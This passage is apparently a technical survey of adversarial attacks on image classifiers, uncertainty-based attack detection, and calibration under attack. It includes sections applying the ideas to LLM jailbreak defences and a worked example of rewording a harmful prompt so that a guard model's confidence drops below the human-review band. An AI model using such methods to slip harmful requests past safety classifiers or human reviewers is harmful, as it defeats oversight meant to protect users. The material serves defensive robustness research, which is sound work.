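The theorem allows a network to mislabel an altered image as long as its confidence is low, so Feng and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could be used to detect attacks. The attack first changed the label and then lowered the uncertainty. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remainder over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejected all the clean images first 12.5%.

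On digits, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60%, while the three methods that need less computation scored between 18 and 27%. On clothing, it scored 41% and the other three scored between 24 and 29%. On CIFAR-10, where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is impractical, the other three all scored about 20%. Their uncertainty estimates were counterproductive, leading the system to reject genuine images and keep the attacks. Even an attack that targeted only the label, not the uncertainty, brought these three methods down to between 25 and 39% on digits. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method closest to the theorem's ideal, did best, as the argument predicts, but it only slightly beat random rejection on digits and did worse than random rejection on clothing.

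These results are much worse for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than Gal and Smith's. Feng and colleagues allowed larger pixel changes (up to 0.3 for digits) and used an attack better suited to a random target, averaging ten networks per step. Gal and Smith drew one new network from the distribution at every step, so each step followed the weaknesses of a single network. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) shows how much averaging can matter. A Bayesian network that its developers had trained on adversarial examples kept 37.6% accuracy when each step used one random draw, compared with 30.6% for a similarly trained ordinary network. When Zimmermann averaged over several draws, the Bayesian network's accuracy fell to 30.3%, so it no longer had an advantage.

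Earlier evidence for Bayesian robustness also failed re-examination. Carbone and colleagues had reported 97% accuracy under attack for a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network on digits. Feng and colleagues examined the code and found that very large raw scores had caused many gradients to round to zero, the same gradient masking that extreme confidence produces in text classifiers. After they corrected this and another error, accuracy under attack was 2.2%. They also re-examined a companion study by Smith and Gal, which had used dropout uncertainty to detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. After its software errors were fixed, detection was no better than chance. These results don't affect the theorem, since none of the networks meets its conditions.

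An attacker can also target only a model's uncertainty. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) trained a small Bayesian network on digits and tested it on images of letters, for which its predictive entropy was high, as it should be. Slight changes to the images nearly erased the difference in entropy between digits and letters. Lowering the entropy of letters took more effort than raising that of digits. This helps defenders somewhat, because an attacker has to lower the entropy to get past a filter.

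### Whether attacks lie far from the data

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Each detector relied on some supposed difference between adversarial and natural images. Several had worked very well against attackers who didn't know about them. One network, trained to put adversarial digits in a separate class, caught 98.5% of such attacks. When Carlini and Wagner attacked that network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than in the earlier attacks.

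One detector provided an almost literal test of the claim that attacks lie far from the data. It measured how close an image's internal representation in the network was to those of training images with the same label, and flagged images that were too isolated. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images scored as *more* typical than the originals 80% of the time. A defender of the argument could reply that this measure is crude and that a perfect one would give the opposite result, but a crude measure may be all that a real system has available.

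Detection looked more promising on images of digits, partly because of a quirk in those images. Their borders are almost always black, and another detector worked because typical attacks left faint marks there. An attacker can avoid being detected this way by leaving the border unchanged, and CIFAR-10 images have no such border. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property intrinsically separates adversarial images from natural ones. Much of the evidence for Bayesian detection comes from digits, so it deserves some caution.

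The detector that used uncertainty was the hardest of the ten to beat. It ran the network 30 times with dropout and flagged images for which the runs gave different results. When Carlini and Wagner attacked without taking the detector into account, it caught 75% of the altered digits and 95% of the altered CIFAR-10 images. It still caught 60% in their first attempt to evade it. They then looked for images that many random versions of the network would all mislabel in the same way, and 98% of these evaded the detector. Evading it required changes nearly twice as large on digits, where they were becoming visible, and about five times as large on CIFAR-10, where they remained invisible.

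Researchers still build detectors on the same premise. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) describes one that slides a patch across an image and measures how unstable the classification becomes as the patch covers different parts. Adversarial images consistently scored higher than clean ones, so the detector flags any image above a threshold. The 2017 detectors also relied on differences that were real for the attacks they were tested on, so this result doesn't show that the new detector would catch other attacks.

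### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detection is not much easier than robust classification, even though a detector only has to flag an input as adversarial, while a robust classifier has to label it correctly.

Call a detector robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an altered image x′, the classifier works as follows:

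1. Run the detector on x′. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the detector's label for that image.

The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original image x, which is within ε/2 of x′. The search may find a different image x″, but the label is still correct. Since x and x″ are both within ε/2 of x′, x″ is within ε of x, and the detector gives the correct label to every image it accepts within that distance of x.

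A robust classifier can also be turned into a robust detector. If the classifier is robust at ε/2, the detector can reject any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. If the detector accepted an image x′ at distance ε from x with a wrong label, every image within ε/2 of x′ would have that wrong label, including the one halfway between x and x′. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is right by assumption, so the detector must reject x′. Robust detection and robust classification are therefore equivalent, apart from a factor of two in distance and the time needed to search nearby images.

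The constructed classifier is far too slow to be practical, but Tramèr uses it to check published claims. One detector for CIFAR-10 reportedly reached 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9, with rejections of altered images counted as successes. If that were true, a slow classifier could reach 75% against changes of size 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had results that implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, though none of their papers claimed such an advance. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke a number of them.

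Tramèr argues that robust classification seems to be limited by a lack of data, not computing power. If unlimited computing time could make it easy, the implied classifiers would be less surprising. Adversarial training already reaches perfect robust accuracy on its own CIFAR-10 training images, but far lower accuracy on new ones. The construction uses no additional data and spends its extra computing time only after training has finished. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees, which weak attacks can't inflate, fit the theorem well. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed detector reached 37% at a pixel limit of 8/255, and the best guaranteed classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

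A network that met both of Gal and Smith's conditions with full coverage would be a robust detector, at least for changes too small to turn one class into another. Building one should therefore be about as hard as building a robust classifier, which researchers have not managed in many years of work. Perfect uncertainty remains possible in principle, and human vision suggests that robust classification is too. High detection rates on particular attacks don't show that a detector is robust. *USAD* (2026), a statistical detector that takes uncertainty into account, caught essentially all images from one standard attack at a pixel limit of 3/255 or more, but the theorem concerns the worst attack within a limit, for which the detection rate can be much lower.

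### Training a model to be unsure about attacks

A more constructive response is to train for uncertainty directly. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) addresses a weakness of ordinary adversarial training, which teaches a network to be confident and correct on images altered up to some limit. Just beyond that limit, the network often stays confident but gives a wrong answer. The paper's method teaches the network to become less confident as the alteration grows, in the hope that it will stay unsure beyond the limit.

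Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels. For the other half, the method searches for the alteration δ, within a limit ε, that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class. The network then learns to match a blend of the right answer and an even spread over all K classes:

target = λ × (correct label) + (1 − λ) × 1/K, where λ = (1 − |δ|/ε)¹⁰

Here |δ| is the largest change to any pixel. With ten classes, a change of one tenth of the limit gives λ = 0.35 and a target of 41% for the correct class. At half the limit, λ is 0.001 and the target is close to 10% for every class. After training, the system rejects any image it classifies with confidence below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set this threshold so that the system rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images.

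They compared the method with ordinary adversarial training and gave both networks the same option to reject images. Both had trained only on attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The figures below are error rates on the images that an attacker could get accepted, so lower is better.

| Attack | House numbers: ordinary | House numbers: calibrated | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: calibrated |
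|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Twice the pixel limit | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Limit on Euclidean distance | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Limit on the sum of all changes | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| Limit on the number of pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

The calibrated network was much better against kinds of attack it had not trained on. It was also more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images before any rejection, with an error of 10.1% against 16.6%. Stutz and colleagues tested it thoroughly, with seven attacks, most of which tried to raise the confidence of wrong answers, restarting some many times. On house numbers, however, the best single attack run produced an error of 23.6%, while the worst case over all runs was 39.1%. Different runs were succeeding on different images, so a better search may well succeed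 on more.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues later built stronger attacks in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), and much of the advantage disappeared. When attacks could change each pixel by about twice as much as in training, the calibrated network was robust on 5.5% of house numbers and 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images, even when rejecting an altered image counted as a success. Ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold did slightly better, at 11.8% and 10.5%. On handwritten digits, the calibrated method kept a large lead, at 75.5% against zero. All these attacks limited the change per pixel, so they don't show how much of the improvement under other limits was real.

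Chen and colleagues also measured a drawback of rejection that most studies ignore. For 99.3% of the digits they tested, the calibrated network rejected some version that differed by no more than 0.02 per pixel, a change that shouldn't affect the answer. An attacker who can't get a wrong answer accepted can therefore still get nearly any legitimate input rejected, which may be harmful enough when a car is reading a speed limit sign. Their own method searches a small neighbourhood of the input and rejects if the predicted label changes, instead of thresholding confidence. This is a fast approximation of Tramèr's method for building a detector from a classifier. Its best version was robust on 18.7% of house numbers and 21.9% of CIFAR-10 images at the doubled limit.

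### Which premises carry over to jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks do fall outside what the model has learned, as the argument claims. A prompt that ends in a string of random-looking characters is unlike normal text, and a measure of unfamiliarity might flag it. But many jailbreaks are fluent prose, and a harmful request can concern a subject that the training text covers thoroughly, so a chatbot may have little epistemic uncertainty about how to answer. A defender needs a measure of uncertainty about whether to refuse, and training can cover a subject well without teaching the model to refuse every form of harmful request about it.

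The theorem's conditions are even harder to transfer to chatbots. The invariances for a photograph are changes such as shifts and small distortions, but for a harmful request they would include every rewording, translation and fictional framing that leaves it harmful. A chatbot with those invariances would refuse every version of any request that it refuses in plain form, so meeting the condition would already solve much of the jailbreak problem. The balls in the proof are also defined by a measure of distance, and there is no agreed measure for prompts that reflects whether they ask for the same thing.

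Rejection carries over to chatbots most easily, since they can already refuse. Some jailbreak detectors block prompts based on the entropy of the chatbot's output. The drawback also carries over, because a system that rejects whatever is unfamiliar would turn away many honest users who write in rare dialects, submit computer code or misspell their questions.

Tramèr's theorem does not apply to jailbreaks. His proof adds two distances together, and he points out that it fails even for some image attacks, such as those that cover part of a picture with a patch, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't add up in this way. A classifier that rejects an altered photograph of a cat still hasn't identified the cat, whereas a model that blocks a harmful prompt has already responded correctly, so there is no hidden label to recover. Detecting jailbreaks could therefore be easier than detecting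 adversarial images. But an attacker can also rewrite the whole prompt, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to estimate how much that helps.

The experience with fixed attacks also applies to language models. The 12 language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked had much the same history as the ten image detectors of 2017.

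## What adversarial training does to confidence in image models

Adversarial training is the main method for making an image classifier harder to attack, and it usually lowers the classifier's confidence. Whether this improves calibration depends on the inputs and on how overconfident the model would otherwise have been.

Research on image models has linked robustness and calibration in several ways that are easy to confuse. Training a model against attacks can change its calibration. Within a single model, predictions can also be worst calibrated on the images that are easiest to attack. A developer interested in security would want to know whether calibrating a model makes it harder to attack. Neither finding shows that it does, and the evidence for that claim is much weaker.

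### The training objective

Ordinary training searches for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L over images x and their labels y:

min over θ of E[ L(x, y; θ) ]

The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. It is zero when that probability is 100%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Adversarial training replaces each image with the most damaging version that an attacker could make by adding a change δ no larger than ε:

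min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines as finding the worst-case change within a given radius of the image. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding weights that do well even on those worst cases.

Developers can rarely solve the inner problem exactly, so they approximate the solution with an attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes an image in several small steps that each increase the loss, and after each step it moves any pixel that has passed the limit back within it. Developers then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and attack the next batch using the new weights.

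Adversarial training typically uses the logarithmic loss, which is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. It therefore rewards accurate probabilities, even though the objective has no explicit calibration term. Because the loss is computed on attacked images, it rewards probabilities that are accurate on those images. The same confidence may be too low on clean images, which are easier to classify.

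### A one-dimensional example

A problem with a single number as input shows the effect exactly. Suppose there are two equally common classes. Inputs from the positive class follow a normal distribution centred at +1, inputs from the negative class follow one centred at −1, and both have a variance of 1. Dividing one density by the other gives odds of exp(2x) in favour of the positive class, so the true probability is

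P(positive | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

A standard model whose score is proportional to x will learn a slope of 2. At x = 1, it gives the positive class a probability of 0.88, which is correct.

If an attacker can shift every input by up to 0.5, the most damaging choice is always the full shift towards the other class, which moves the two centres to +0.5 and −0.5. The odds become exp(x), so adversarial training learns a slope of 1. At x = 1, the adversarially trained model gives a probability of 0.73, which is correct for an attacked input but too low for a clean one, whose true probability is still 0.88. The standard model gives 0.88 in both cases, which is too high for the attacked input.

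| Model | Inputs | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (slope 2) | Clean | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Standard (slope 2) | Attacked | 79.6% | 69.1% |
| Adversarially trained (slope 1) | Clean | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| Adversarially trained (slope 1) | Attacked | 69.1% | 69.1% |

Each model is calibrated on the kind of input it was trained on, but its confidence is off by 10 to 11 points on the other kind. No single slope works for both, because the right slope is 2 for clean inputs and 1 for attacked ones. A more flexible curve wouldn't help either, since an input at x = 1 looks the same whether or not someone has shifted it.

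The two models also have identical accuracy. Both choose the positive class whenever x is above zero, so the attacker succeeds equally often against each. Adversarial training has the same effect here as dividing the standard model's scores by a temperature of 2. In a real network, it also adds robustness by changing which features of an image the network relies on. But the example shows that these are separate effects of the training, and that lower confidence can occur without greater robustness.

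### Seventy-one pairs of networks

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) looks for these effects in real networks. It compares 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image models, with standard networks of the same architectures. Most of the networks classify CIFAR-10 or the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The paper measures each network's confidence on clean images, on images altered by PGD, and on images altered by Squares, an attack that makes random changes until the label flips and needs only the network's outputs.

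The adversarially trained networks were generally less confident. The standard networks were highly confident in almost all their predictions, including the wrong ones. Under PGD attacks, they were more confident when wrong than when right.

Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the average confidence of wrong predictions, not as confidence in excess of accuracy. A network that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident is perfectly calibrated, but its overconfidence on this measure is 80%. If its confidence fell to 60% while its answers stayed the same, its overconfidence on this measure would fall to 60%, although the network would now be underconfident by 20 points. The finding that adversarially trained networks are consistently less overconfident therefore doesn't show that they are better calibrated.

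The paper reports a much lower average expected calibration error (ECE) for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones on clean CIFAR-10 images (0.19 against 0.67), but 0.67 is hard to believe as an ordinary ECE. Most of these standard networks label about 95% of clean images correctly, with high confidence, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy should be only a few percentage points. The paper's formula can measure anything from the average gap to the largest one, and 0.67 would be more plausible as the largest gap in any group of predictions. On CIFAR-100 under PGD, the adversarially trained networks did no better than the standard ones (0.23 against 0.22), though Grabinski and colleagues caution that ECE means little when nearly every prediction is wrong. They also state that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

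The results on detecting errors are clearer. The table shows the AUROC of confidence for two architectures on CIFAR-10. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones.

| Architecture | Training | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Standard | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
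| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

An AUROC of 0.09 is far worse than guessing. Under PGD, a filter that rejected this standard network's least confident predictions would mostly discard correct answers and keep wrong ones. Adversarial training reversed the ranking but made error detection slightly worse on clean images.

Grabinski and colleagues found that adversarially trained and standard networks were about equally good at detecting errors under Squares, an attack they had not trained on, when averaged over the whole collection of networks, although the two adversarially trained networks in the table did well. On the two CIFAR datasets, the standard networks were also at least as accurate under Squares. They conclude that adversarially trained networks overfit to the kinds of attack they saw in training. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a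 standard network was right on only 11% of images under Squares, while adversarially trained networks of the same architecture were right on 42 to 57%. However, that comparison includes very few networks.

Squares may also be easy to detect because it stops as soon as the label changes. This probably leaves the image just across the boundary between two classes, where confidence tends to be low. An attacker who knew about a confidence filter could continue until the model gave the wrong answer with high confidence. Neither attack in the study was designed to get past such a filter, so the AUROCs don't measure security against an attacker who adapts to it.

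Adversarial training was not the only influence on confidence. Two unusual designs had low confidence with or without it. Their low confidence did not make them better calibrated, because they were underconfident when right and comparatively confident when wrong. One network with a learnable activation function, the simple operation applied between layers, stayed confident in its right answers and was much less confident in its wrong ones. This is only one network, but it suggests that architecture may account for part of the effect.

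### Why later comparisons disagree

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 326 ImageNet classifiers and found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration. It also compared 11 adversarially trained models directly with standard counterparts. Under attack, the adversarially trained models kept 52% of their clean accuracy on average, compared with 12% for the standard ones. But their clean accuracy was lower (74% against 82%), and their calibration error was higher (0.0068 against 0.0056). The calibration measure combines ECE with a class-by-class version and gives much smaller numbers than ECE alone. The difference in calibration is weak evidence, since it was significant only at the 20% level.

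Hesse and colleagues then repeated the comparison with three architectures that Grabinski and colleagues had used on ImageNet, and got the opposite result, so the answer depended on the choice of models. The average ECE was 27% for the standard networks and 9% for the adversarially trained ones. An ECE of 27% is unusually high for a standard network. ResNet-152, another standard network in the same study, had an ECE of 5%.

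Studies may disagree largely because their networks differed in how overconfident they were before adversarial training. Suppose adversarial training lowers a network's confidence by 10 points relative to its accuracy. A network that was overconfident by 12 points would then be overconfident by only 2, so its calibration would improve, while one that was overconfident by 2 points would become underconfident by 8, so its calibration would get worse. Studies of badly overconfident networks would therefore find a benefit, and studies of well-calibrated ones would find harm.

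Some of this drop in confidence is also appropriate, because adversarially trained models make more mistakes on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench categories with standard models. The adversarially trained models' average clean accuracy was 7.7 to 29.5 points below that of the best standard model, depending on the category. A model becomes underconfident only if its confidence falls further than its accuracy.

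Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested a wide range of current adversarial training methods with the same architectures, data augmentation and attacks. Several methods raised accuracy under attack but made uncertainty a poorer guide to which predictions were wrong. A system that rejects uncertain inputs can then let more errors through, even though the model makes fewer. Suppose 100 attacks fool one model 50 times and its filter catches 40 of the errors, so 10 get through. If a more robust model is fooled 40 times but its filter catches only 20 of the errors, 20 get through.

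As a remedy, Sournac and colleagues propose training a network to output an amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities. With three classes, evidence of 7, 0 and 0 gives probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Evidence of 79, 9 and 9 gives the same probabilities, but the total is ten times larger, which can represent greater certainty. During training, an attack searches for the image alteration that changes the evidence most, and the network learns to keep the evidence stable. On CIFAR-10, this gave a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking than earlier methods.

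### Images that are easy to attack

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, compared different images on a single network instead of comparing networks. For each test image, they used a Carlini and Wagner attack to estimate the smallest change that would alter the predicted class. They then sorted the images into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest to attack, and measured calibration in each group on the unaltered images.

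On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, standard networks were more accurate and more confident on groups of images that were harder to attack. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy in every group, but the gap was generally largest for the easily attacked images and close to zero for the most robust. On ImageNet, however, the networks were relatively well calibrated even on the most easily attacked images, and Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may have reduced overfitting.

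An image that a tiny change can push into another class lies close to the boundary between classes. A model should be unsure about such images, but standard networks are often confident anyway. Some correlation between closeness to a boundary and miscalibration is almost unavoidable, however. When a network is right about nearly every image in a group and almost certain of its answers, its confidence and accuracy can't differ much. Most errors, and therefore most of the possible miscalibration, occur near the boundaries.

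Qin and colleagues used the pattern to improve calibration. Their method builds on label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly uncertain labels. With K classes and a smoothing amount s, the target for the right class is

target = 1 − s + s/K

With ten classes and s = 0.1, the network learns to give the right class 91% and each of the others 1%. Ordinary label smoothing uses the same s for every image. Qin and colleagues' adaptive version gives each of the ten robustness groups its own target, and updates it after every pass through the training data:

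new target = old target − α × (confidence − accuracy)

The confidence and accuracy come from separate validation images of similar robustness, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a group has 95% confidence and 80% accuracy. With α = 0.005, its target falls by 0.075 percentage points per pass. If the gap doesn't close, the target falls from 100% to 92.5% after 100 passes. Well-calibrated groups keep targets near 100%.

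| Method | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.49% | 6.11% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% |
| Label smoothing | 1.07% | 2.76% |
| Adaptive label smoothing | 0.64% | 2.27% |

Adaptive smoothing also gave more stable predictions across repeated training runs. Its advantage grew on CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other common corruptions, where it cut the average ECE from 16.7% to 6.4%. In the same study, confidence-calibrated adversarial training had an ECE of 7.95% on clean CIFAR-100 images, higher than standard training. A method that lowers a model's confidence on attacks can therefore make its calibration worse on ordinary inputs.

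None of these results shows that adaptive smoothing made the network harder to attack. The method uses attacks only to sort the images and then trains on clean ones, and Qin and colleagues report no gain in accuracy under attack. The results on damaged CIFAR-100 images suggest that the method mostly changed the network's confidence rather than its answers. ECE fell from 18.2% to 13.2%, while accuracy went from 52.0% to 52.1%.

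### Inverse adversarial training

If adversarial training makes a network underconfident, more training might restore the lost confidence. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with images that the network classifies correctly but with very low confidence. In its main example, a standard network correctly labels a photograph of a Samoyed dog with 40.1% confidence. An ordinary attack makes the network choose another breed with 76% confidence. An inverse attack under the same limit on pixel changes leaves the label correct but lowers the confidence to 2.3%.

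The inverse attack looks for a small alteration that minimises the sum of two losses:

loss = (distance from the right label) + λ × (distance from an even spread over all K classes)

Both distances are cross-entropies, the logarithmic loss that ordinary training uses. The first term keeps the answer correct, and the second lowers the confidence. At the minimum, the right class has probability (1 + λ/K) / (1 + λ). With K = 10 classes and λ = 5, this is 25%, and each wrong class has 8.3%. A larger λ lowers the confidence further but reduces the right class's lead, so a search that stops short of the minimum is more likely to change the label by accident.

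Inverse adversarial training adds the altered images to the training data with their correct labels, which teaches the network to be more confident about them. Cheng and colleagues also combined it with ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the combination was about as robust to PGD as ordinary adversarial training alone, and it was better calibrated under the inverse attack when the pixel changes were small. Ordinary adversarial training alone gave some protection against the inverse attack, because it raises the lowest confidence an attacker can produce near a training image.

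The evidence is preliminary. The paper is an unfinished draft in which two tables meant to compare the methods are empty, and the main comparison uses one small network. The calibration score adds up signed errors, so overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. Inverse adversarial training on its own gave some resistance to PGD, but that could be because it trains on altered images with correct labels, as ordinary adversarial training does, rather than because it corrects underconfidence.

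### Whether calibrating a network makes it robust

Temperature scaling can improve calibration, but every adversarial example still fools the model. So if a calibration method makes a model more robust, the gain must come from something else the method changes during training.

Robustness can help calibration in the other direction. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, define an image's robust margin m as the smallest lead, in raw score, that the right class has over its closest rival anywhere within a given distance of the image. They prove that with K classes

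ECE ≤ (K − 1) × E[exp(−m)]

If there are ten classes and the right class's logit is at least 7 higher than any other on every image, the expected calibration error (ECE) can be at most 0.8 percentage points. A training method based on this idea improved calibration on small image tasks without reducing accuracy.

The theorem has little bearing on today's robust networks. An image that an attacker can get misclassified has a margin of zero or less, so it adds at least 1 to the average. With ten classes, once attackers can defeat more than one image in nine, the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%, the highest possible ECE. Many of the CIFAR-10 networks that Grabinski and colleagues collected fail on 40 to 60% of images under attack. The converse of the theorem is false, since a network can have a low ECE and tiny margins. Keeping the right answer under attack doesn't guarantee calibration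 either, because an attack can make a model arbitrarily overconfident or underconfident without changing its answer, as *CalCErt* (2026) notes in a study of medical image classifiers.

Some training methods aim to improve calibration under attack. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) proposed one, adversarial calibration training, in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, and the benefit they report is better calibration. The best evidence that a calibration method can also add robustness comes from *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025). CLIP is a model that classifies images by matching them to short text descriptions. Lu and colleagues found that attacks often lower CLIP's uncertainty while making it wrong, so they added a term to adversarial training that keeps the model's evidence for each class similar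 on clean and attacked versions of an image. The figures below are average accuracies over 16 datasets under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with a very small pixel limit of 1/255.

| Training | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial training | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| With a term that matches probabilities | 45.1% | 28.8% |
| With a term that matches evidence | 54.2% | 30.6% |
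| With the evidence term's direction reversed | 36.7% | 24.4% |

The evidence term recovered half of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, but it raised accuracy under attack by only about 2 points. A competing method without the term reached 30.5% accuracy under the same attack. The term's mathematical form also mattered a great deal, as measuring the mismatch between clean and attacked evidence in the opposite direction made the model less accurate on both clean and attacked images.

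Besides improving calibration, the term directly trains the model to respond to an attacked image as it would to the clean one, which would make labels harder to change even if the confidences were badly wrong. Lu and colleagues' model was both more robust and better calibrated than the competing methods under a stronger attack, but the experiment can't show that the better calibration caused the greater robustness.

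## Attacks that change a model's confidence instead of its answer

An attacker may be able to get past a system that acts on a model's confidence by changing only that confidence, not the model's answer. Suppose a guard model gives a harmful prompt a 40% probability of being harmful. The model wrongly labels it safe, but the system sends every prompt between 10% and 90% to a human reviewer, who would catch the mistake. If the attacker rewords the prompt so that the probability falls to 5%, the model still labels it safe, but nobody reviews it.

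A defence that relies on a model's confidence is weak if attackers can easily manipulate that confidence. Researchers have measured how easily confidence can be manipulated mostly on image classifiers and on language models that answer test questions, not on jailbreaks.

### Forms of the attack

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, study small changes to an input that shift a model's confidence as far as possible but leave its predicted label the same. They define four forms:

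- **Underconfidence attacks** lower the confidence of every prediction, which can flood human reviewers with cases that don't need them.
- **Overconfidence attacks** raise the confidence of every prediction, so that errors get past a filter.
- **Maximum miscalibration attacks** raise confidence in wrong predictions and lower it in right ones. The attacker has to know which predictions are wrong.
- **Random confidence attacks** move each prediction to a randomly chosen confidence, which can look plausible but means nothing.

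Maximum miscalibration has a theoretical ceiling. With K classes, the confidence of the top class can't fall below 1/K, so the largest possible gap is 1 − 1/K for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. For a model with accuracy q, the highest expected calibration error (ECE) is

q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

A model that sorts images into 100 classes with 88% accuracy could therefore reach an ECE of 99%.

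### How far confidence moves

Obadinma and colleagues attacked two image classifiers, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer. The attacker saw only the output probabilities and could change each pixel by up to 5% of its range. The attack tried random changes for up to 1,000 steps and kept those that moved the confidence in the desired direction without changing the label. The table shows results for the ResNet-50, whose accuracy in every row was 88.1% on CIFAR-100 and 97.2% on German traffic signs.

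| Attack | CIFAR-100: ECE | CIFAR-100: average confidence | Traffic signs: ECE | Traffic signs: average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 91.6% | 1.9% | 98.0% |
| Underconfidence | 54.0% | 46.5% | 39.6% | 59.1% |
| Overconfidence | 12.4% | 99.6% | 2.9% | 99.8% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 60.6% | 50.2% | 41.9% | 59.7% |
| Random confidence | 55.8% | 51.4% | 39.9% | 59.9% |

The overconfidence attack does the most to get errors past a filter that rejects uncertain predictions, yet it can improve the ECE, the standard measure of calibration. On traffic signs, it barely affects the ECE. If a model is right 97.2% of the time, raising every confidence to 100% produces an ECE of only 2.8%, but the filter would then catch none of the errors. On CIFAR-100, the attack lowered the vision transformer's ECE from 6.4% to 4.3% because the model had been underconfident.

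Raising a model's confidence takes more queries than lowering it. For CIFAR-100 images that the ResNet-50 classified with about 90% confidence, an attacker needed an average of 9 queries to lower the confidence by 10 points and 37 to raise it by the same amount. For the vision transformer, the averages were 20 and 884. This helps a defender who rejects uncertain inputs, but most predictions at 90% confidence are correct, so raising confidence in a wrong one may take a different number of queries.

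These attacks can also be hard to detect. On CIFAR-100, a detector that looks for unusual frequency patterns in an image perfectly separated clean images from ordinary label-changing attacks, with an AUROC of 1.00. Its AUROC fell to 0.71 against underconfidence attacks and to 0.52, close to guessing, against overconfidence attacks. When the overconfidence attacks used the model's gradients, the AUROC was 0.94. An attacker may not need to query the target model. Underconfidence attacks built on the vision transformer raised the ResNet-50's ECE from 5% to between 10% and 20%, depending on the search method.

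### Which defences helped

Obadinma and colleagues then tested defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. These are some of the results on CIFAR-100, all for a ResNet-50 except the last row:

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE, clean | ECE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 5.2% | 60.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 3.4% | 64.3% |
| Recalibration with a flexible curve | 87.6% | 2.0% | 68.1% |
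| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 4.8% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 3.5% | 43.1% |
| Misleading the attacker's search | 88.0% | 3.8% | 22.5% |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 5.1% | 21.8% |
| Highly robust network from RobustBench | 69.0% | 13.7% | 24.8% |

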